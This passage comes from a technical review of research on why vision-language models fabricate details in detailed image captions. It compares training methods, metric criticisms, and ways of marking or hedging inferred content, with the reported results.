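The method starts with the question test from the monorail example. Gemini writes about 13 questions that the caption answers and marks the vision-language model's ten answers to each. Gemini then rewrites the caption to remove or soften details that answer unknown questions, which are those the model gets wrong more often than a chosen threshold allows. A lower threshold removes more detail, and a threshold of 100% leaves the caption unchanged. In their main tests, Yanuka and colleagues used a strict threshold of 20%, so a question counted as unknown if the model got it wrong more than twice in ten tries. LLaVA-1.5-7B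 failed an average of 6.3 questions per DOCCI caption, almost half, and the edits shortened the average caption from 122 words to 81.

Three models were trained on either the original or the edited captions. For 20 images per model, three crowdworkers compared each statement in the model's caption with the image, and a majority vote decided whether the statement matched the image.

| Model | Training captions | Statements contradicted | Coverage | Words per caption |
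|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Edited | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
| TinyLLaVA | Original | 51.8% | 31.4% | 100 |
| TinyLLaVA | Edited | 34.5% | 22.5% | 53 |
| PaliGemma | Original | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | Edited | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

(The contradicted share here is out of all the statements in the generated caption. The paper's formula divides by the number of reference statements instead, but its results fit only this reading, since LLaVA's 33.4% contradicted and 66.6% supported add up to 100%.)

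The share of false statements halved for LLaVA and fell by a third for TinyLLaVA. PaliGemma improved by two points, which could easily be chance with about 175 statements per model. LLaVA's captions also lost a third of their coverage. The shorter caption may be better for someone who wants to know whether a room has a mirror, but someone looking for a lost object may prefer the longer one and accept more errors.

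A developer can choose between them by changing the threshold. Given a photograph of a lamp on a wooden dresser, LLaVA trained with a threshold of 90% gave an improbable description of a vase held up by two thin sticks. With a threshold of 20%, it described a brown wooden desk with a lamp, a mirror on the wall and a tiled floor.

Yanuka and colleagues tried two general filters for data quality, which helped much less, improving accuracy only slightly. We would expect this if the captions are good but poorly suited to a particular model.

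### Learning not to stop

Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that detailed captions also teach a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can make out. After each sentence, a language model either starts another or ends its answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token.

Yue and colleagues first examined what affects whether a model stops or continues a description, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 500 detailed descriptions. The model became more likely to stop when they added noise to the image, which made less of it recognisable. It became less likely to stop when they attached a second, unrelated image or hid the first 30 tokens of the description. The text was the same length each time, so length can't explain these changes. The model seems to compare what it has written with what it can extract from the image, and to become more likely to stop once the two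 match.

Ordinary training makes the model less likely to stop when it has described everything it can make out. Suppose it has described the woman, the infant and the lawn, and gives stopping a 40% probability. The training caption goes on to mention the watch, and the model gives the caption's next word a 30% probability. The loss raises the probability of that word and lowers the probability of every alternative, including stopping. This effect builds up over thousands of captions written by people who can see more detail than the model can.

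The fix that Yue and colleagues propose leaves the end token out of the calculation wherever the caption continues:

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's raw score for token $j$, and $y$ is the next token in the caption. In the example, the next word's probability becomes 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and training adjusts only the words' probabilities relative to one another. Where the caption ends, the loss is the usual one, so the model still learns to stop.

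They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for one more pass over LLaVA's 150,000 instruction examples, which it had already seen. With the changed loss, the share of captions with a fabricated object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. Recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions, fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%, and the captions became about a quarter shorter. The ordinary loss on the same data brought no lasting improvement. Because the training captions hadn't changed, this experiment isolates one way detailed captions do harm.

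The same idea can identify harmful training examples. Yue and colleagues gave an example a bad score if it discouraged stopping where a reference model was inclined to stop, and a good score if it taught stopping where that model would have continued. They then trained the original LLaVA from scratch on different subsets of the data.

| Examples removed | Average length of training text | Average length of output | Captions with a fabricated object |
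|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% |
| Worst 20% | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% |
| Random 20% | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% |
| Best 20% | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% |

Removing the best examples hardly changed the length of the training text, but the model's captions became 74% longer. So a model doesn't simply copy the average length of its training captions. Each result comes from a single training run, though, and even removing examples at random lengthened the output by a fifth, so small differences between rows mean little.

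The changed loss made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.5's score on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The score was 85.9 before and 86.0 after. The method affects how long the model keeps writing, but not its ability to recognise objects.

### Do shorter captions simply contain fewer errors?

KnowAda halved the length of LLaVA's captions and *Less is More* cut it by a quarter, so both methods may work just by making the model say less. Counting the captions with at least one error favours short captions. Even the share of statements that are wrong can fall when captions get shorter, because contradictions become more frequent as a caption goes on, as Yanuka and colleagues found.

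The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' finding that fabrication doubled. After training on Qwen's descriptions, the share of responses with a fabrication rose from 31.2% to 62.7%, but the share of mentioned objects that were fabricated rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. If each object carried an independent risk of error, those figures would imply about five objects per response before training and ten after. Much of the doubling may therefore come from naming more objects.

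Yue and colleagues tested the objection by shortening the original model's captions in two cruder ways. They cut off the end of each caption, or made the model more likely to produce the end token. Both methods reduced fabrication, so the objection is partly right. But each either removed fewer fabricated objects than the changed loss did or lost more real ones. About 72% of the objects that the original model mentioned and the retrained one left out were fabricated. Dropping objects at random would have removed mostly correct ones, because the original captions averaged 2.45 correct objects and 0.90 fabricated ones.

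The evidence for KnowAda is more mixed. Yanuka and colleagues trained LLaVA on captions from which they had removed whole sentences, and on captions that Gemini had simplified by taking out difficult details without testing the model. KnowAda gave a better balance of accuracy and coverage than either. They also ran a version of KnowAda that removed random information instead of what the model had failed on, and this turned out to be a much tougher competitor. The automatic scores were:

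| LLaVA-1.5-7B's training captions | Statements contradicted | Coverage | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 33.7% | 109 |
| Random details removed | 34.7% | 23.9% | 55 |
| Unknown details removed | 33.7% | 25.8% | 55 |

Random removal achieved 12.5 of the 13.5 points of improvement. Yanuka and colleagues take the remaining difference as confirmation that unknown information is harmful, but one point is weak support for the probing procedure. Random removal also takes out many unknown details, since almost half of the questions were unknown, but it must leave many in, and the model trained on those captions did nearly as well. For LLaVA, most of the benefit seems to come from training on less detailed captions.

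The PaliGemma results add some support for the sceptic's view. Training on edited DOCCI captions left the model's output about the same length and barely improved its human ratings. But on a larger set of 95,000 machine-written captions, the edits cut its output from 70 words to 48 and the contradicted share from 44.1% to 35.0%. Coverage barely changed, going from 38.4% to 38.2%, so the lost words had evidently conveyed almost nothing true about the image.

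The ReflectCAP fine-tuning result is the hardest to reconcile with the objection. Models trained on ReflectCAP captions were more accurate than models trained on human captions and also covered more of the image. If models could become more accurate only by saying less, coverage should have fallen.

Some evidence also suggests why captions get worse towards the end. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked three older models to describe 500 COCO images, then repeated the test with only the central third of each image. Fabricated objects appeared earlier in the captions for the cropped images. The same happened when the prompt already contained two sentences about the image and asked for other details. In both cases, the model ran out of recognisable content sooner. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models fabricate to keep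 a description coherent and complete, and that length itself isn't the cause.

The fabrications also tended to recur. When Zheng and colleagues worded the same task five ways, about 70% of the fabricated objects appeared in more than one of the five responses. We would expect this repetition from a model that guesses what usually appears in such a scene, rather than one that makes random errors.

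Caption length is therefore only partly a rival explanation, because annotation conventions also determine length. PixMo-Cap's annotators, for example, had to speak for at least 60 seconds. If long captions teach a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can see, the convention still causes the fabrication, even if no particular detail in the captions does.

### Does more detail always mean more fabrication?

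The strongest objection is to how hallucinations are measured. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO images, then checked by hand the objects that the CHAIR metric marked as fabricated. More than 55% of the marks were wrong.

Some of the mistakes came from matching words without regard to their meaning. CHAIR counted a passenger in a description of seats for passengers, an orange in "orange juice", a bowl in "toilet bowl", and a car in a caption that said there were no cars. Others arose because human annotators often leave out objects such as a laptop's keyboard, a distant traffic light or the table under a plate. Detailed captions contain more figurative phrases and mention more small objects, so both kinds of mistake make them look less accurate than they are.

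This criticism weakens the CHAIR results in *Less is More*, because a model that stops earlier also mentions fewer of the small, real objects that CHAIR would wrongly mark as fabricated. On FaithScore, which uses a vision model to check each statement against the image, the same retrained model improved only from 87.0 to 88.4. The share of unsupported statements therefore fell by about a tenth, whereas CHAIR's share of fabricated objects fell by about a quarter. The criticism applies less to KnowAda and ReflectCAP, which scored whole statements using detailed references, the image or both.

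Feng and colleagues also tried to show that a model can give more detail without fabricating more. An early mistake or vague phrase can mislead a model later in the same caption. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people after writing a sentence that contained "several", but counted four when the researchers hid that sentence. Their method therefore has the model write short facts about an image in parallel, each without access to the others, and then combine them.

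The improvement was small. Feng and colleagues scored captions by using CLIP to compare sentences with parts of the image, in both directions. In one setting, LLaVA-1.5's recall rose from 25.5 to 25.8 and its precision from 28.3 to 28.4. MiniGPT-4's recall rose from 25.3 to 26.2, but its precision fell from 25.8 to 25.7. CLIP is also poor at assessing fine detail, as they point out. These scores show that captions can include more detail without losing much accuracy overall, but they can't show whether a model got the time on a watch right.

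*Cure or Poison?* (2025) gives a clearer example by writing the instruction into the image instead of supplying it as text. For Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced the share of captions with a fabricated object from 32.3% to 24.7%, and a published example shows a more detailed caption that includes the colours of clothes and small pieces of text. The same change made InstructBLIP and LLaVA worse. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) still found more fabricated objects in detailed captions, but it too tested older models.

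More detailed captions don't always contain more fabrication, which is consistent with the training experiments. A model can usually make out some things that it doesn't mention, and a better prompt or decoding method can get the model to describe them with little added fabrication. This differs from training the model on captions full of things it can't make out. The ReflectCAP experiment shows both effects in the same models, since one set of captions added true detail and the other mostly added errors.

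### Does the effect shrink as models see better?

The prompts with three human captions give the widest comparison because Min and colleagues tested them on eight models. The table lists the models in order of their factuality when the prompt contains no examples.

| Model | Factuality without examples | With three examples | Change in factuality | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1 | 49.4 | −14.7 | −2.1 |
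| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3 | 49.9 | −18.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9 | 64.9 | −7.0 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5 | 63.2 | −9.3 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3 | 71.3 | −5.0 | +3.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9 | 77.1 | −1.8 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2 | 73.4 | −5.8 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 | 81.9 | −1.7 | +3.4 |

The more accurate models generally lost less, and they used the examples to convey more of the image. The larger Qwen3-VL model lost slightly more than the smaller one, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. That would make sense if the larger model's extra capacity went mainly into language. In Nikandrou and colleagues' test of cultural objects, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was hardly better than the 4-billion one at naming things from images. But better models also handle long prompts better, so comparing more and less accurate models can't separate the effect of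 sharper vision from that of a greater ability to follow examples.

Fine-tuning results suggest the same conclusion. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports that, after fine-tuning on DOCCI, 28.4% of the 3-billion-parameter model's sentences were unsupported, compared with 20.3% for the 10-billion-parameter model. Their captions were almost the same length. But there are no figures from before the fine-tuning, so the larger model may already have been more accurate.

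Those figures also show that training on DOCCI doesn't always make a model inaccurate. LLaVA-1.5, which had no DOCCI training, had 40.6% unsupported sentences in shorter captions. Onoe and colleagues had human raters compare LLaVA-1.5 with PaLI 5B, which had learned captioning from DOCCI and COCO. The raters judged PaLI's descriptions more accurate for 34% of images and LLaVA's for 32%, although PaLI's were about a third longer. Neither comparison shows how DOCCI affected any one model, because the models and the rest of their training also differed. But both suggest that a model's underlying ability can matter more than whether its training captions were too detailed.

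Nobody appears to have repeated the fine-tuning experiment on a model as strong as the best ones of 2026. The effect depends on how much more the caption writer can make out than the model being trained, so it is probably smaller when a strong model learns from human annotators. It need not shrink for small models, though, because their developers often train them on captions from large models, and those captions may become more detailed as the large models improve. For example, LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, was later fine-tuned on captions from a 2025 model.

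For the same reason, a developer can't adapt a dataset once and reuse it for every model. Of the questions that a model failed in Yanuka and colleagues' tests, all three models failed only about half, so each model would need its own round of questions and its own version of the captions.

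## Can captions mark inferred content instead of leaving it out?

Removing details that a model can't establish makes its captions more accurate, but it also removes useful content. LLaVA's coverage fell by a third when it was trained on KnowAda-edited captions. Some inferences are also useful. Zhai and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat's paws reaching out from behind a door. A robot that infers the rest of the cat can avoid pushing the door into it.

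A caption can include inferred content and mark it as inferred. Researchers have tried labelling whole captions, putting brackets around individual objects, and adding hedges. Marking helps a reader only if the marked statements are more likely to be wrong than the unmarked ones, and few of these experiments measured whether they were.

### Labelling whole captions

*Clue* (Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) classifies captions by five relations between text and image, and a caption can have several at once. It adapts the idea from theories of discourse, which describe how one sentence restates, explains or continues another. The examples here are for Anna's photograph.

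| Relation | What the caption does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Describes what the image recognisably shows | A woman holds an infant on a lawn |
| Subjective | Gives the writer's reaction or opinion | What a lovely baby |
| Action | Describes a process of which the image shows one moment | A woman rocks an infant to sleep |
| Story | Gives background or tells a free-standing story | She is looking after her sister's son |
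| Meta | Says how, when or where someone took the picture | Close-up taken in Lisbon |

Two linguistics students labelled 10,000 image-caption pairs. Half the captions came from the web dataset Conceptual Captions, and five leading captioning models of 2019 generated the rest. Crowdworkers had done the task poorly in pilot studies, but the students agreed closely on the 300 pairs they both labelled (kappa = 0.81).

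Alikhani and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels for the web captions and used it to label all 3.3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions. They trained a captioning model that received each image's label as an extra input, so a user could ask for a particular kind of caption. For comparison, they ran the same kind of model without labels. The annotators judged 300 captions for each setting.

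| Share of captions judged | No label | Visible requested | Meta requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 52.1% | 79.9% | 42.8% |
| Story | 51.3% | 16.0% | 17.3% |
| Subjective | 11.4% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 31.2% | 32.8% | 46.5% |
| Irrelevant to the image | 12.2% | 12.3% | 21.4% |

Requesting a Visible caption changed what the model wrote about more than how often it was right. It removed most of the stories and opinions, which is a large effect given that the labels came from a classifier with an F1 of only 0.57. But the share of captions that didn't match the image stayed at 12%, and mentions of where the picture was taken rose from 5.3% to 8.6%.

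The results for Meta show that a model can learn which words go with a label without always learning when those words fit the picture. When asked for Meta captions, the model added words such as "screenshot" and "view", and its share of irrelevant captions rose to 21.4%.

Readers rated 86% of the Visible captions "good", compared with 74% of the captions from the model without labels, and preferred the Visible captions in 68.2% of direct comparisons. Average ratings for relevance to the image were almost identical, at 4.43 and 4.40 out of 5.

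These labels are too coarse to mark "mother" as inferred. A caption counts as Visible if it is meant to describe what the image shows, so "A mother holds her baby in a park" would probably qualify. A model asked for Visible captions would still write "mother" about as often as it appears in such captions.

### Why the standard score did not improve

Although people preferred the Visible captions, their CIDEr score was slightly lower than that of the captions from the model without labels, 0.958 against 0.964. For single words and one reference caption, CIDEr measures the match in wording as

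$$\text{score}(c, s) = \frac{g(c)\cdot g(s)}{\lVert g(c)\rVert\,\lVert g(s)\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the generated caption, $s$ is the reference, and $g$ lists the words in each with a weight for rarity. The full measure also compares phrases of up to four words and averages over the references.

Suppose the reference for Anna's photograph is "A mother holds her baby". Give "a" a weight of 0, "woman", "holds" and "her" a weight of 1, "mother" and "baby" a weight of 2, and "perhaps", which annotators rarely write, a weight of 4. The scores are then:

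| Generated caption | Score |
|---|---|
| A mother holds her baby | 1.00 |
| A woman holds a baby | 0.65 |
| Perhaps a mother holds her baby | 0.62 |

The false caption gets a perfect score because it repeats the annotator's guess. The hedged caption scores worst because the reference contains no hedge, and the penalty is larger because "perhaps" is rare. With several references, the wording that most annotators used usually scores highest. Developers who choose between models by such a score therefore favour the one that best reproduces the annotators' habits. Alikhani and colleagues themselves used CIDEr to decide which version of their captioning model to evaluate.

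They explain the lack of improvement similarly, saying that the references contain the same mix of relations as the rest of the data. That explanation is incomplete, because they ran this comparison only on images whose reference captions were labelled Visible. Classifier errors may have let other kinds of caption through. The labels may also have failed to bring the wording any closer to a particular writer's.

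Scores that compare meaning have problems with hedges too. Brink (2025), in *Using Vision and Language models for Uncertainty-Aware Image Captioning*, found that BLEURT penalised hedging and BERTScore overstated how similar captions were. SBERT was more consistent but not sensitive enough to how certain the wording sounded.

### Brackets around inferred objects

Zhai and colleagues marked individual objects instead of whole captions. Before that, they looked for what causes models to fabricate objects by varying the size of the language model, the amount of fine-tuning data and the image resolution. They had each model describe 100 images in detail and used GPT-4 to check the objects named in the descriptions.

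| What changed | Captions with a fabricated object | Share of objects fabricated | Coverage of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's language model: 7B, 13B, 33B | 82%, 79%, 82% | 25.3%, 23.8%, 21.8% | 33.6%, 33.6%, 31.3% |
| InstructBLIP's language model: 7B, 13B | 72%, 64% | 22.3%, 16.7% | 29.8%, 33.6% |
| Fine-tuning examples: 80,000, 158,000, 2.4 million | 72%, 82%, 87% | 19.7%, 25.3%, 23.3% | 32.7%, 33.6%, 47.5% |
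| Image width in pixels: 112, 224, 336 | 79%, 74%, 64% | 21.7%, 19.3%, 16.0% | 32.0%, 32.8%, 33.4% |

(The paper's table on the amount of data has the headings of the two fabrication columns the wrong way round. The figures here follow its other tables.)

A larger language model helped InstructBLIP but made little difference to LLaVA. The model trained on 2.4 million examples had a slightly lower share of fabricated objects than with 158,000 examples, and much higher coverage. More data seemed to make fabrication worse, but the captions written after the larger training run were almost 300 words long and named twice as many objects.

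Resolution had the most consistent effect. For the lowest setting, Zhai and colleagues shrank the images to 112 pixels and enlarged them back to 224, so the encoder received the same number of pixels with less detail. Comparing the 112- and 224-pixel settings therefore isolates the effect of detail fairly well, although a difference of 5 captions in 100 could be chance. They also tested resolution on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the first row of those results is identical to the first row for the 13-billion-parameter model, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

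Zhai and colleagues inspected some of the training captions, which GPT-4 had written from COCO's labels, and concluded that it hadn't added any objects missing from the labels. They attributed the problem to labelled objects that were very hard to see, such as passengers behind a train window or a person at a table with little more than their hands visible. This explanation is plausible, but they support it with only three example images and don't count how often it applies.

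To mark such objects, the researchers ran a separate object detector on the training images. If the detector missed an object that COCO's annotators had labelled, the researchers put brackets around it in the caption, as in "a train with [people] inside". They then fine-tuned LLaVA on these captions. In the table, the last column is the product of the other two.

| Model and objects | Objects per caption | Share fabricated | Fabricated objects per caption |
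|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary training | 9.31 | 25.3% | 2.36 |
| 7B, outside brackets | 7.63 | 17.1% | 1.30 |
| 7B, inside brackets | 1.66 | 63.9% | 1.06 |
| 13B, ordinary training | 8.92 | 16.0% | 1.43 |
| 13B, outside brackets | 7.23 | 11.6% | 0.84 |
| 13B, inside brackets | 1.30 | 62.3% | 0.81 |

An object inside the brackets was almost four times as likely to be fabricated as one outside them in the smaller model, and more than five times as likely in the larger one. But only about half of the fabricated objects were in brackets, and more than a third of the bracketed objects were real.

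The paper's headline 44% reduction in hallucination refers to the smaller model, whose rate fell from 25.3% to 14.0%. The reduction depends on a scoring change that stopped counting fabricated objects as errors if they were in brackets. When all fabricated objects are counted, the smaller model produced as many per caption as before and the larger one slightly more, so the brackets marked fabrications for readers but didn't prevent them. Under the same scoring, coverage rose from 33.6% to 37.6% in the smaller model and from 33.4% to 39.3% in the larger one, so adding the brackets didn't reduce how much the captions covered.

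This experiment also supports the idea that true captions can teach a model to fabricate. Nearly all the bracketed objects in the training captions were in the images, according to COCO's labels, but most of the objects the trained models bracketed were not. The models had learned to name things that tend to be present but hard to see, and to bracket them.

### A dial for inference

Zhai and colleagues also built a control that lets a user choose how much the model infers. They had GPT-4 write 10,000 captions that mentioned only objects the detector had found, and combined them with 23,000 captions that also mentioned the missed ones. They froze the model and trained one additional layer, $W$:

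$$M'(x) = H\big(B(x) + \varepsilon\, W B(x)\big)$$

$B(x)$ is the model's internal representation just before it outputs a word, and $H$ turns that representation into a score for each word. The control value $\varepsilon$ was −1 for captions limited to detected objects and +1 for the others. Users of the model can set $\varepsilon$ to any value in between.

In the smaller model, 26.6% of objects were fabricated at +1 and 20.9% at −1. Coverage was 32.8% at +1 and 33.9% at −1, so restricting inference didn't make the model find fewer real objects. The drop in fabrication is real because this version used no brackets. But ordinary LLaVA fabricated 25.3% of objects, so the reduction from that baseline is about 17%, much smaller than 44%.

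The larger model improved much more, from 16.0% with ordinary training to 6.4% at −1, with coverage of 34.4%. Part of that improvement may again come from not counting bracketed errors, because this model had kept the brackets. Its share was 14.6% at +1, 14.4% at +0.5 and 13.8% at −0.5, so almost all of the change across the dial's range came between −0.5 and −1.

### Can models tell what is inferred?

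Most developers can't pay linguists to label millions of captions, so they would need a model to do it. *CORDIAL* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Anantha Ramakrishnan and Lee, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can recognise the relations that Alikhani and colleagues defined. When each caption had a single correct label, the best of twelve models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a macro-F1 of 0.349. A small classifier trained on CLIP features reached 0.427, and random guessing scored 0.152.

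The models did about as well as the classifier on Visible captions but worse on Story and much worse on Meta. Part of this gap comes from the test, which uses Alikhani and colleagues' rule for choosing a single label. The rule counts any caption with a Meta element as Meta, even if it also describes the image. A trained classifier can learn this from examples, but a prompted model may reasonably label such a caption "Visible". When Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues accepted several labels per caption, the classifier's lead over the best model prompted without examples shrank from 38.6% to 5.6%. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

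Developers already ask models to mark inferred content. *MMFineReason* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to caption images for a large reasoning dataset. The prompt includes the rule "Separate What is Seen from What is Inferred". Each caption has one section for visible components, another for inferred properties and a third for anything illegible or unclear. One of the prompt's examples of an inferred property is that a person is a teacher, with a note that this comes from the question text.

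Noting the source is better than writing "teacher" alone, because a reader or a later model can check it. But the prompt's section for inferred properties is meant for information from the question or from the conventions of a subject, such as geometry. The prompt has no obvious place for a guess like "mother" that is based on visible cues, so the captioning model could still list it as visible.

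We also don't know whether the rule reduces fabrication. Lin and colleagues checked the dataset's reasoning and answers but don't describe a similar check of the captions. When they added the captions to the training answers, one logic benchmark improved by 1.1% but math benchmarks didn't, so they left the captions out of the final training.

Other developers want inferences left unmarked. The video prompt in *MetaCaptioner* (2025) instructs a model to state facts and inferences directly and to avoid phrases such as "The following inference...". The aim is probably to cut filler, and the prompt requires inferences to be based on the supplied material. Still, a model trained on the resulting captions can't use the wording to distinguish inferences from facts.

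A developer can also identify inferences correctly and then reward them. In *Evian*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag the inferences and factual claims in training answers. A second model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its reasoning, its factual claims and how well the remaining visual description matched the image. A plausible but unsupported inference gets 3 for reasoning, one point more than an answer with no inference.

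The caption "A woman holds an infant on a lawn" would get 2 for reasoning, 2 for factual claims because it makes none, and 5 for matching the image, an average of 3.0. If it said "mother" instead of "woman" and the tagger marked the word as an inference, the reasoning score would rise to 3 and the average to 3.3. The score for matching the image would stay at 5, because Jia and colleagues rewrite or remove the tagged parts before scoring the match. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring examples would therefore prefer the caption that guesses "mother".

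### Training models to hedge

Unlike brackets, hedges need no explanation. Training a model to hedge requires captions with a measure of confidence. *HL Dataset* (Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt, 2023) provides these for 14,997 COCO images. Annotators described the scene, the action and the likely reason for the action, and other people rated their confidence in the captions. Like Sherlock, the dataset keeps interpretation separate from ordinary description.

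Brink added hedges to these captions according to the confidence ratings and fine-tuned BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, on them. The model used hedges better than before, but they didn't consistently match people's judgements of how certain the captions should be. Reinforcement learning was unstable. LLaVA matched people's judgements better on average without this training, although repeated phrasing may have helped it.

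The original human captions had the worst match, which suggests that the ratings themselves were a poor guide. Even accurate ratings would have recorded the readers' confidence, not BLIP-2's.

Research on text models offers a way to base hedges on the model's own confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) samples several answers to a question, estimates how confident the model is in each assertion, and has another language model add a matching hedge to the sentence. The edited answers become training data. If this method were applied to captions, a model that wrote "mother" in eight out of ten samples would learn to write "probably the mother", expressing uncertainty that ordinary training leaves only in the model's probabilities.

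The weakness of this method is that it measures a model's consistency rather than its accuracy. If all the training captions say "mother", the model will write "mother" in all ten samples and no hedge will appear, even if a fifth of the women are aunts. The method would therefore miss guesses that annotators share. It should work better for details on which annotators differed.

Some evidence suggests that models have useful information about their own errors that they don't express. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two models' stated and internal confidence on degraded images and found that internal confidence was a better guide to their errors. For text models, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that, by default, the doubt most hedges express doesn't match how often the model is wrong, but that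 explicit prompting or fine-tuning improves the match.

*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a vision-language model to give one confidence score for its description of the image, which may be a dense caption, and another for its reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which keeps a high reasoning score from masking a low visual one. For example, scores of 0.9 for reasoning and 0.3 for vision give 0.45. But the visual score covers the whole description, so it doesn't show which detail is doubtful.

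A later test suggests that such scores often depend little on what the model has written. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the text that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before giving its scores, and the model's visual confidence barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, this rose to between 70% and 79%. A score that hardly depends on the description is a poor guide to which descriptions contain errors, although a model could in principle judge its confidence directly from the image and still be right on average.

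### When every statement carries a hedge

Blind readers were better at judging doubtful captions when the wording stressed that the captions might be wrong, but a warning on every sentence would soon lose its meaning. Zhai and colleagues' scoring method would even reward this overuse, because it doesn't count fabricated objects in brackets as errors. A model that bracketed every object would have a fabrication rate of zero.

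The Brier score is a standard measure for forecasts that penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence, and *VL-Calibration* bases its visual training signal on it. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Suppose that 80% of the women in a set of photographs are the infants' mothers, and that visible cues let the model divide the set into two halves, where the figures are 95% and 65%.

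| What the model states | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| "Mother" as a certainty every time | 0.20 |
| A 50% chance every time | 0.25 |
| An 80% chance every time | 0.16 |
| 95% in one half and 65% in the other | 0.14 |

A model that hedges every detail scores worse here than one that states every detail as certain, and a model scores best when its confidence matches the evidence. Applying this score to ordinary captions requires converting each hedge into a number, but *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* notes that people interpret hedges quite differently. "Probably" might mean 60% to one reader and 85% to another.

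Training examples can also discourage blanket hedging. *CertainlyUncertain*, a set of 178,000 questions about images, includes pairs in which researchers edited an image so that a question could no longer be answered. Fine-tuning on these examples improved the models' performance. The same approach could work for captions. In one version of Anna's photograph, the watch face would be sharp and the caption would give the time. In the other, the watch face would be blurred and the caption would describe it as unreadable. The images would otherwise be identical, so a model that always hedged or never hedged would get one caption wrong.

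Nobody appears to have trained a current model on dense captions with hedges matched to its own limits and then checked whether its hedged statements are wrong more often than its unhedged ones. The bracket experiment comes closest, but it covered only objects and used an outside detector to select which ones to mark. A stronger test would also include relationships, names and fine details, and would compare the targeted hedges with the same number placed at random.

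## How much fabricated detail has other causes?

Some fabricated detail has little to do with how people write captions. A model may mention wheels under a skateboard because skateboards usually have them, rely less on the image as it writes, process images poorly, or have been rewarded for guessing in later training.

These causes can combine with annotation conventions, so their shares of the errors don't simply add up. Suppose a model mentions 10 small details per caption and gets one wrong. If a convention of writing more detail doubles the mentions to 20, and weaker vision doubles the error rate to 20%, the model makes four errors. Fixing either problem alone would remove two of them, but fixing both would remove only three.

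### What the model expects to see

A language prior is what a model expects from words alone, before it takes the image into account, including which objects usually appear together. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested such expectations by editing real photographs to contradict them. They erased one of two objects that usually go together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, or gave something an unlikely attribute, such as quills on a squirrel. They then asked models about the changed part. For comparison, they asked models to count objects in crowded, unedited photographs.

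| Model | Erased object | Unlikely attribute | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50.1% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.5% | 55.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.0% | 56.3% | 69.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.6% | 54.4% | 64.2% |

These scores are percentages of correct answers. Many questions are deliberately misleading, such as one that asks what the missing wheels are made of, so the scores don't show how often a model would invent wheels in an ordinary caption. But the failures seem to have different causes. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B to reason step by step, its score on unlikely attributes rose to 63.4%, but its counting score fell to 58.3%.

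*FREAK* (2026) also used pictures with a small detail that contradicts common sense. People answered 86.7% of its questions correctly, and the models did much worse.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) tested the prior without editing any images. People had checked each sentence of captions from several models. The study paired these sentences with random images and measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each one. The sentences marked wrong got higher probabilities than those marked correct, so fabricated sentences tend to be ones a language model rates as probable whatever the image shows.

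This is strong evidence that priors matter, but it doesn't show where they come from. Few captions mention that a skateboard has wheels, so a model probably learns to expect them mostly from other text. It could learn to expect "mother" from novels, captions or both.

A model's priors from before caption training also can't explain the ReflectCAP experiment, where the same model became more or less accurate depending on which captions it was trained on. The two causes may well work together, with the model learning from captions that a material or a relationship belongs in a description, then using its prior to fill in the most likely one.

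### Does the model stop using the image?

Another explanation is that a model relies more on its own words, and less on the image, as a caption gets longer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured this by running a model with and without the image features. For each word $w$, they calculated

$$\Delta_t(w) = \log P(w \mid \text{image, text so far}) - \log P(w \mid \text{text so far})$$

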